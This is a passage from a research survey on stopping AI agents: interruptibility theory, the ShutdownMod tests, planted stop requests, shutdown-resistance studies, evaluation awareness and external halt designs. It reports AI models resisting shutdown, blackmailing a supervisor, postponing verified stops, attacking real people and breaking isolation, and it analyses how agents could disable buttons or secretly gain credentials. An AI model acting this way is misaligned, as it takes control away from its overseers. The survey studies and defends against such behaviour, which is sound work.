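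Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether the overseer will press the button. The overseer presses it with probability 0.4, so the agent guesses "no press". Researchers then tell the agent that they will force a press with probability q and otherwise not intervene. The probability of a press becomes q + 0.4(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 1/6. An outsider who sees the guess change at q = 1/6 can solve for the 0.4. If the guess also changes when researchers force the parts to be faulty, the state of the parts must affect whether the overseer presses the button.

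If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the reconstruction may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a nearly optimal policy after any such intervention.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat agents that act over many steps. Their method offers the agent a choice of two goals. It must take an action n times in a given state, and either get a certain result at most k times or get it more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these, and the value of k at which it switches reveals how probable the result is. If P is the true probability, n the number of sub-goals the agent can chain together, and δ its highest failure rate relative to an optimal agent, the error is at most

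√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 for n = 10 and 0.07 for n = 100. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015 even at n = 100, more than the probability itself. So an agent can be competent by this standard and still know nothing about a rare event, and overseers usually hope that stops will be rare. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results. Their theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, which is not the case if shutdown is permanent.

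Neither theorem fully covers stop signals. The 2024 theorem covers interventions on variables such as H, but not agents that can disable their own button. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it to such agents. The 2025 theorem covers agents that can disable their button, but it recovers only the effects of the agent's actions, and do(H=h) is not one of them.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the second kind of result to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. The recovered transition probabilities still do not, in general, identify how two parts of the state affect each other at the same moment. They may show that faulty parts and button presses occur together without showing whether the parts would still be faulty if someone prevented the press. If the agent sees only part of the state, low regret does not guarantee that anyone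 can recover the transition probabilities.

### Why H may be impossible to find or edit

Even where the theorems apply, they establish only that the agent's policy carries the same information as a causal model. A printed multiplication table and a calculator carry the same information about small numbers, but only the calculator contains a procedure for multiplying. Changing how the table multiplies would require altering every entry. Similarly, a network might respond to stop signals through thousands of separate habits, from which an outsider could compute a rule for H.

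Even a network that computes with a causal model may not store H as a separate variable. Nayebi proves that, under certain minimality assumptions, any two nearly optimal agents must draw the same distinctions when deciding, but each may encode them differently as long as no information is lost. Suppose a network stores whether the parts are sound and whether the overseer is behaving as usual. Since the usual behaviour is to press when the parts are faulty, these two facts together determine whether there is a press. To set H to "no press", an editor would have to set the second fact to "as usual" if the parts are sound and to "not as usual" if they are faulty, so no fixed value works in both cases.

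Editing a model's activations sometimes works as an intervention should. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and others on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers edited the activations to change the model's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that a sequence model can contain editable variables. But the researchers knew what an Othello board consists of, so they knew what each edit should change.

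The faulty-parts variant suggests a test for a stop signal. After an edit that sets H to "no press", the model should predict continued running but still give sound parts a probability of 0.6. If that probability rises to 1, the edit has worked like an observation. To run this test, the designer must know which other facts depend on the press and which cause it.

### Planning with a separate model

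A designer who cannot find a graph inside the language model can build one outside it. Upreti and colleagues point out that an external world model gives developers a specific object to inspect. Developers could also edit it.

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) combines a language agent with a small learned model of the task. The task is a graph whose nodes each have a status, such as pending, completed or failed. The small model predicts how each available action would change these statuses, and the language model sees the predictions when it chooses an action. If the language model's own prediction disagrees strongly with the small model's, the system has the language model revise its prediction or reconsider the action.

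In tests on four planning benchmarks, the combined system completed 83.8% of tasks. A language agent that replanned without the small model completed 66.8%, and the next-best combination completed 76.6%. The language agent was a simulation based on the behaviour of GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, so the benefit for newer agents could be quite different.

These tests involved no stop signal. A designer could add H to the small model and fix it at "not pressed", and the small model would then score working at 10 and disabling at 9. But the language model still chooses the action, and its own scores may be 6 for working and 9 for disabling. If the agent uses a weighted average of the two models' scores, it leaves the button alone only when the small model has more than three quarters of the weight. A check for disagreement would also keep drawing the language model's attention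 to the false assumption. Holtman's argument applies if the small model alone ranks the actions, but then the agent can't use what only the language model knows.

The separate model can also mistake a correlation for a causal effect. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies agents that work through several connected services, such as payment and shipping. It proves that when a hidden factor influences both the recorded actions and their results, even the best predictor fitted to observations makes errors in predicting the effects of interventions, and more observations cannot remove those errors.

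Their system builds a causal graph from what the agent's own actions in one service do to the others. In their experiments the graph helped most in tool-use tasks, where the dependencies directly determine which actions work. They also show how much testing the graph needs. If there are m true links and the agent has at least N opportunities to test each one, the probability of missing any is at most

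m × e^(−Nqr),

where q is the probability that the relevant action happens at a given opportunity and r the probability that the system detects the response. To keep the risk of missing any of 10 links to 1%, with r = 0.8, the agent needs 18 opportunities per link if q is 0.5 and about 8,600 if q is 0.001. Developers want q to be as close to zero as possible for the link between disabling the stop button and failing to halt. The bound also says nothing about false links, and in this system one apparent confirmation is enough to add a link.

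### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Training can make an agent indifferent without any variable for H. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. How a stop affects what the agent learns depends on how the learning rule scores an action whose consequences the overseer cut short.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. This reduces the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers did not intend the rain and the human interventions to be part of the task.

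Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, as if the agent had itself chosen to halt. An agent is safely interruptible if it nevertheless learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Both of the rules they compare keep a table of values for each action in each situation, and update the value of an action from the reward that follows plus the value of the next step:

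- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent took it.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the agent actually took.

Suppose the running example has two steps: the agent decides whether to disable the button, then finishes the job for a reward of 10, unless the overseer makes it stand idle for 0. When the agent is stopped, Q-learning still credits the first step with 10, because finishing was the best next action, while Sarsa credits it with 0, the value of the forced action. With a 0.4 chance of being stopped, Q-learning therefore values leaving the button alone at 10 and Sarsa values it at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Both value disabling the button at 9, so only the Sarsa agent disables it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They also adapt an idealised agent for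 all deterministic computable environments and prove a weaker form of the result for it.

Their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so some presses must have no effect during training. If the agent always halted at the edge of a cliff, it would never learn the value of its other actions there. The probability that a press works rises towards 1 over time. Under one of their schedules for this probability, with its constant set to 1, about 7% of presses would still do nothing after a million steps.

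*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises this to any process that replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Of the four methods it compares, "virtual" Sarsa updates with an action from the agent's own policy, like the repaired version, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that took place. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. In one test, agents could disable an off switch on the way to a goal. In another, they could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made their later actions partly random.

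| Learning method | Value of working in the running example | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | 6 | Yes | No |

The methods that ignored the off switch also ignored the damage from the whisky, because the switch and the whisky both work by replacing the agent's actions. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by recording drunkenness as a change in the world and interruptions as changes to the agent's action. This choice can also go wrong if the overseer stops the agent by cutting its power and the next situation is recorded as "switched off", where no action earns any reward. Q-learning then assigns a value of 0 to the stopped episode and 6 to working, and learns to disable the button.

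In Langlois and Everitt's third test, a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor caught them every time. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that got caught, even though they earned less reward, because their behaviour showed the supervisor that the reward was wrong.

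These results are hard to apply to language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly over policies could be made safely interruptible. Language-model agents are often trained by such methods, which make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If stopped runs score low, this training resembles the evolution strategies more than Q-learning. A language model has also learned about off switches from its training text. A learning rule that never rewards avoiding a stop does not remove that knowledge, and the model may use it in a plan.

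### Crediting a stopped run

Developers who want to train a language-model agent without penalising it for being stopped could leave stopped runs out of the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. In the faulty-parts variant, if the overseer stops only half of the faulty jobs, the jobs that remain in the data are worth (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.8 = 8 on average. If the agent gives up 0.5 on every job to make faults more obvious, so that the overseer stops all the faulty ones, the remaining jobs average 9.5. Replacing faulty parts beforehand gives an average of only 9, so training would favour getting stopped on faulty jobs over fixing them.

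Developers could instead credit a stopped run with the reward it would probably have gone on to earn. Q-learning does this with its value for the best next action, and a language-model agent would need a separate network to estimate the remaining reward. Suppose the agent has 6 points left to earn on a job, the chance of a stop is 0.4, and the estimate is 4:

- leave the button alone: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2
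- prevent the stop: 6

Avoiding the stop raises the agent's score by 0.8, so training favours any way of avoiding it that lowers the score by less than 0.8. If the estimate is 8, the agent scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 by leaving the button alone and 8 if it is certain to be stopped, so training rewards it for seeking a stop.

Avoiding a stop that has probability p is worth p(V − V̂), where V is the true remaining reward and V̂ is the estimate. If disabling the button loses 1 point, training favours disabling it once the estimate falls below 3.5. If pressing the button also loses 1 point, training favours pressing it once the estimate exceeds about 7.7. The designer no longer needs a correct causal graph, but an error in the value estimate restores the same incentive that an error in the graph would have.

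These errors are unlikely to average out, because overseers choose which runs to stop. If the overseer stops every faulty job and the fault doesn't show in the agent's record, the estimator is trained only on jobs with sound parts and always predicts 10. A stopped job that would have earned 2 is then credited with 10. If the agent can save half a point of effort by fitting worse parts, which the overseer always notices, it gets 10.5, compared with 10 for a job done with sound parts.

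To correct the estimate, developers need to see how stopped jobs would have ended. Orseau and Armstrong require that some presses have no effect, so the agent would finish some of the jobs the overseer tried to stop, and developers could see the results. Developers can allow that in a simulation, but an overseer who presses a real button needs the agent to halt.

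## How language-model agents judge whether a stop request is real

In the earlier examples, a button press reached the agent as a bit with one fixed meaning. A language-model agent often receives a stop request as a sentence in a context that also holds its instructions, the files it has read and the output of its tools. The agent has to infer who wrote the sentence, whether that person is entitled to stop it, and what they are asking it to do.

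If H stands for a request from the overseer, a mistake in any of these inferences resembles attaching H to the wrong variable. An agent that halts because a web page contains the words "all agents must stop" has responded to a proxy. An agent that takes the overseer's message for a trick has missed the signal, and one that reads the message as an order to hurry has found the signal but misunderstood it. This comparison describes only the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network stores H or calculates with a causal model.

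Like the agent that had to tell a real press from a falling rock, an agent that tries harder to avoid stopping for fake requests will tend to ignore more genuine ones. Suppose stopping for a fake request loses the agent 10 points and ignoring a genuine one loses it 100. If it can't tell them apart, it does better to stop whenever more than one request in 11 is genuine. An attacker who sent twenty fake requests for every genuine one would make it better to ignore them all, and so could defeat the stop signal without blocking any messages.

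### The ShutdownMod tests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured how often current agents stop when a request arrives in the middle of a task. Their method turns any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

1. Take a recorded task, including the agent's messages and the results of its tools.
2. Cut the record off at some point.
3. Insert a stop request, show the result to a model and record its response.

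The record can come from a source other than the model under test. The test software never runs the task commands the model proposes, so the tests measure how the model responds but not whether a running process would end.

The records came from three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of software problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks for a command line, and SWE-chat of recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each source and tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions, which makes 63,000 tests. The requests were:

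- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
- a production incident that needed the agent's computing resources
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler
- a notice that the team had cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, with an order to stop

The researchers chose the positions of the stop requests at random, so a request did not depend on anything the agent had done. In that respect, the tests resemble setting H to 0 rather than waiting for an overseer to decide. They therefore provide evidence about Carey and Everitt's condition for obedience, that the agent shuts down under do(H=0), but not about whether the agent would try to prevent a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant.

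The agent could also check who sent the request. Its instructions included a short code that identified the trusted operator's cryptographic key. When the request came, the agent could stop, postpone, or refuse without checking the signature, or it could have the software verify the signature before deciding.

With this option available, agents postponed, refused or kept working in 3.6% of the tests built from Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% of those from SWE-chat and 0.8% of those from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 accounted for most of these failures. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of the tests from each source.

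The wording of the request greatly affected whether some models complied. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of production-incident requests but only 2.3% of cancellation notices. Cancellation notices had the lowest failure rate on all three sources, perhaps because a cancelled task leaves the agent nothing to finish.

### Without a way to verify the sender

Before adding signatures, the researchers ran the same requests on the two benchmarks as plain text, with one position per task and request. Reported non-compliance was much higher than with signatures. On Terminal-Bench 2, it was 47.5% for Qwen, compared with 11.7% when agents could verify the sender, and 23.0% for Fable 5, compared with 0%.

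Part of that gap comes from the scoring. In the tests with signatures, a reply that neither stopped nor continued the task did not count as non-compliance. In the tests without them, it did. The last two columns below count every reply that failed to stop:

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Reported non-compliance with signatures | Did not stop, with signatures | Did not stop, without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
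| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

On this measure, Fable 5's figure still rose almost fourfold, from 6.1% to 23.0%. DeepSeek moved the other way and failed to stop four times as often when it could verify the sender. In most of the extra failures, it neither stopped nor did any work, so it may have had trouble with the more complicated response format.

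Doubt about the sender cannot be the only reason models often failed to stop, because no request was signed and failure rates still varied widely. Fable 5 failed to stop after 70% of the budget warnings on Terminal-Bench 2, but after only 4% of the overseer's emergency halts. Models from the same developer also differed. When the researchers gave 19 models only the plain instruction to stop on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 always complied, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of tasks.

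### Stop requests planted in data

An agent that reads files and web pages should not obey every instruction it finds there, because attackers can plant commands in the data, a technique called prompt injection. Biyani and colleagues tested whether agents resist this by hiding the overseer's emergency halt in spreadsheets, code, database results and other data that agents read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Each model encountered 32 planted requests and had no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistakenly stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

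Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a stop request's origin trade one failure for another, either obeying planted requests or ignoring genuine ones. Gemini stopped for 96% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2 and for most of the planted ones, while Qwen ignored every planted request and almost half of the genuine ones.

The genuine requests came in six wordings, though, and the planted ones in only one. Comparing requests with that one wording makes the trade look less severe:

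| Model | Ignored the genuine emergency halt | Stopped for the planted copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 81% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 4% | 3% | 7% |

A model that could not tell genuine stop requests from planted ones would stop equally often for both, so its rates of ignoring genuine requests and obeying planted ones would add up to 100%. Every model's total was lower than that, and Fable 5's was much lower. The samples are small, with about 50 genuine and 32 planted requests per model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

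The models probably used the text's location to tell genuine stop requests from planted ones. A genuine request came at the end of the terminal's output, in a message with the user's role, while a planted one appeared inside a file or a query result. This cue fails if attackers can also add lines to the terminal's output, where the overseer writes, because a planted request could then look exactly like a genuine one.

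A signature can distinguish a genuine stop request from a planted one, but only if the agent checks it. With signatures available, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of the tests on Terminal-Bench 2 but verified the request in only 6.9%. Every request in those tests was genuine, so an agent that obeyed any text would have scored perfectly, and it is unknown whether the model would have checked planted requests. In tests without signatures, the same model stopped for 12 of the 32 planted requests.

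### The reasons agents gave

A separate language model read the non-compliant responses from the tests with signatures and assigned each one a reason:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request is a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
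| Accepts the request but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

On Terminal-Bench 2, suspicion accounted for 71% of failures to comply with production-incident requests. Most of the suspicious responses came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was real. Qwen also became less suspicious as the recorded task went on, failing to comply with 21.6% of requests in the first tenth of a record and 2.9% in the last.

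When Qwen successfully verified a request on Terminal-Bench 2, it failed to comply in 1.8% of cases, compared with 28.7% when it had no successful check. Verifying the signature may have convinced Qwen that the request was real, but the difference could also arise because Qwen chose when to check. An agent already set on continuing has little reason to verify an order it means to ignore. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the result of the check to a randomly chosen half of the agents, without waiting for them to ask.

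Some agents understood that the budget warning was for them but took it as a reason to work faster. After one warning, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench Verified, 14% of failures to comply with the warning showed this misreading. The warning contributes to the confusion by mentioning a limit that the agent has not quite reached. A signature cannot correct the misreading, because it shows who sent the message and not what the sender meant.

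Some agents carried on even after the software had confirmed the sender, which mistaken identity also cannot explain. These cases made up 61% of non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench Verified and 11% on Terminal-Bench 2. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted.

Some of these cases are less serious than they look. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the labelled failures came from agents that agreed to stop and then chose the "postpone" command, without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. But even if all of these failures had followed a successful check, they would make up less than a third of SWE-chat's non-compliance after verification. In at least some of the remaining cases, the agent had the right signal and put its task first, as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

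The reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. An agent may keep working after a stop request because training made finishing tasks a strong habit, and then write a plausible objection to the request. More than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified gave no reason.

Claude Mythos 5 is a clear example of a model whose stated reasoning does not match its behaviour. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated reruns of the situation, in which the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that the targets were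 simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. An agent's claim that a stop request is fake could be equally unreliable.

### Shutdown scripts and unfinished tasks

The ShutdownMod tests gave agents no opportunity to interfere with the shutdown mechanism, but other experiments did. Thorstad describes one in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

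Thorstad looks most closely at a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he calls the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

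The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. The researchers then added increasingly explicit instructions:

- When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.
- When it added that they should comply even if this interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time.
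- When it gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. But Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that evidence of this resistance shows future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

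No model in the study was doing anything harmful, so the results do not show how a model would respond if continuing its task would cause a disaster. This strong objection also applies to ShutdownMod, where the agents were writing software.

The study also used only one kind of task. ShutdownMod partly fills this gap by testing other models with tasks from three sources and six kinds of request, though all its tasks are software engineering. It also found failures, but at much lower rates and with a different measure, since its agents only had to respond to a request and had no script to get around. In both studies, the agents' goals came from their instructions, so neither shows how an agent would behave if it had acquired a goal of its own in training.

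Thorstad also argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the other twelve models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This fits the results well when the prompt tells models to comply, but without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Thorstad finds these high rates unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. But an overseer who has to stop an agent unexpectedly may not have written an instruction to comply beforehand.

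The last objection is that the models may not have understood what they were supposed to do. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested clearer instructions on three leading models in 2025. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained that the models could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next task. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it. An agent that wanted to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing this. The result suggests that the models had misunderstood what they were being asked to do, much like the agents that mistook a budget warning for a deadline.

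Some agents in ShutdownMod kept working despite clear instructions to stop, even after they had verified the sender. The protocol named the command for stopping, and nearly all the requests told the agent to cease its activity and terminate immediately. Confusion may therefore explain much of the resistance in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, but not all the resistance seen in other models. Thorstad, too, wants developers to make sure stop requests are clear and come with reasons, especially where a catastrophe is possible.

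### Agents that suspect a test

An agent can also doubt whether its situation is real. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

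A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audit of the model comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

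An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can bias shutdown tests in either direction. The agent may stop because it expects someone to grade its obedience, so the tests underestimate how often it would ignore a real overseer. Or it may carry on because it treats the request as part of a fictional scenario, which would make the tests overestimate how often it would ignore a real one. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, models that took their surroundings for a simulation behaved worse.

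Fable 5 never refused, postponed or kept working in 3,000 Terminal-Bench 2 tests with signatures. If those tests were independent, its true rate of non-compliance would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But if it suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, and suspicion always makes an agent comply, only 120 tests would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. No failures in 120 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%. The 96% comes from a different model and a different test, so this calculation only illustrates how much evidence suspicion could remove.

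Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was above 0.9 for both benchmarks even before the stop request. For SWE-chat, which replays real work, it was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 once the judges had seen the shutdown exchange. Replaying real work therefore makes a test harder to recognise, but the shutdown exchange removes much of that advantage. The judges also rated genuine user sessions from another collection as likely tests, with an average of 0.81.

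These scores measure the judges' opinions, not those of the tested agents. One comparison suggests that recognisability had little effect on compliance in SWE-chat. The judges' average score fell from 0.85 for requests early in a session to 0.74 for late ones, but non-compliance stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. This is weak evidence, because early and late requests also differ in how much work the agent has left.

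When AISI tested whether models sabotage safety research, it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. By that reasoning, refusing a stop request in a test is more informative than complying, because a refusal shows that the agent can disregard the request, whatever it believed at the time. An agent that complied may have done so only because it thought it was being tested.

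## Designs that depend less on a correct model

An agent can ignore a stop request only if stopping depends on its own decision. People can also stop it from outside, which depends much less on its model of the world being correct.

### Halting the program around the model

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes a language model from the program that runs it. The model can only write a request to send an email, and a program with access to the account sends it. That program is ordinary software, so engineers can halt it by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

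This kind of halt works even if the agent mistakes a lamp for the stop button or has no concept of being stopped. The people who order it may not need to know much about the agent either. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. Of these, 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

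Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems, though. To stop an agent everywhere, engineers need a complete list of its accounts, copies and helpers. If the agent holds five credentials and the engineers know of four, the fifth is still an omitted channel, but it is now missing from the engineers' list instead of the agent's model.

External halts also leave the agent's objective unchanged. Suppose a task is worth 10 points, engineers will revoke the agent's credential with probability 0.4, and the agent can secretly obtain a second credential by giving up 1 point. An ordinary reward maximiser expects to score 6 with one credential and 9 with two, so it gets the second. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Designers who can't guarantee this could combine the halt with a planning world like Holtman's, in which the agent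 plans as if revoking a credential stops nothing. It then expects to score 10 with one credential and 9 with two, so it doesn't get the second.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for external halts. Perez cites a finding by Schlatter and colleagues that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although the system prompt normally takes priority. External halts are also far from universal. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. When an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, the missing element was usually technical means rather than legal authority.

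### Authenticating the request

Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent identified its owner by that name, so it followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge than a name, but an agent may not check it. Developers could instead have ordinary software verify every shutdown request and directly halt the agent if the request is valid, so that shutdown doesn't depend on the agent checking the signature.

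In the earlier example, an attacker sends twenty fake requests for every genuine one, and the agent loses 10 points for obeying a fake and 100 for ignoring a genuine request. Without a check, the agent loses 100 points per genuine request if it ignores everything and 200 if it obeys everything. With a check that lets through one fake in a thousand and wrongly rejects one genuine request in a hundred, the expected loss falls to 20 × 0.001 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.2 points per genuine request.

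Most of the remaining loss comes from genuine requests that fail the check, perhaps because the overseer has lost the key. Authentication also excludes people who might notice a problem first. Perez contrasts AI agents with escalators, where anyone present may press the stop button. A bystander who sees an agent deleting the wrong files can't stop it if only its owner has a key, so the designer has to decide in advance who else should have one.

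### Redundant layers

In Holtman's interlock agent, the time limit and the ceiling on expected reward back up the stop button in case people can't press it, or can't press it in time.

The three triggers depend on the agent's model to very different degrees. A clock doesn't depend on it at all, but the ceiling uses the reward the agent predicts in its planning world. If the ceiling is 15 and the model predicts 12 for a plan that would really earn 100, the model's error prevents the ceiling from triggering.

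Redundancy is most useful when the layers fail for different reasons. If each of three layers fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance of a fault that disables all three, such as the agent gaining control of the computer that runs them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%.

In another of Holtman's designs, the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose disabling its shutdown button loses 1 point today and would save 4 points next week. An agent that plans one day ahead leaves the button alone, even if its predictions about next week are wrong. Holtman adds that such an agent would be easier to oversee and to defeat in a conflict. The protection disappears if disabling the button gains more points than it loses within the planning horizon, and a short horizon also rules out useful long-term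 work.

### Requiring obedience, vigilance and caution

Instead of assuming that an indifferent agent will leave the human vigilant, Carey and Everitt propose making this an explicit constraint. Their algorithm chooses the policy that maximises the task reward E[R] subject to

- P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, so the agent shuts down when asked (obedience)
- P(C=0) = 1, where C=0 means that the human asks for shutdown whenever they should (vigilance)
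- E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so shutting down does no harm on average (caution)

If any policy meets all three constraints, the algorithm finds one, and by their earlier theorem that policy benefits the human. A mistake in R can make the agent less useful but cannot make it violate a constraint.

Suppose a friendly chat raises the task payoff from 10 to 10.1 but makes overseers reluctant to press the button even after seeing a harmful fault. Under do(H=1), the agent chats because the payoff is higher. The vigilance constraint rules this out only if the agent's model includes the chat's effect on the overseers' decision, which do(H=1) had made irrelevant. The constraint therefore protects overseers only from influence the agent knows about, and the designer needs a better model of overseers to use it.

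The agent may still try to avoid unnecessary stops. If every press in the running example is a mistake, a chat whose only effect is to make presses less likely leaves the overseer vigilant. The agent then chats whenever that raises its expected reward, as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definitions of vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a stop signal. They therefore treat vigilance and caution as targets for approximate methods. For vigilance, designers could have AI advisers debate a plan's merits, require the agent to explain the plan's consequences, and use interpretability tools to help detect lies. For caution, designers could favour actions with small or reversible effects. These methods don't need the full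 utility function, but Carey and Everitt expect some of them to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

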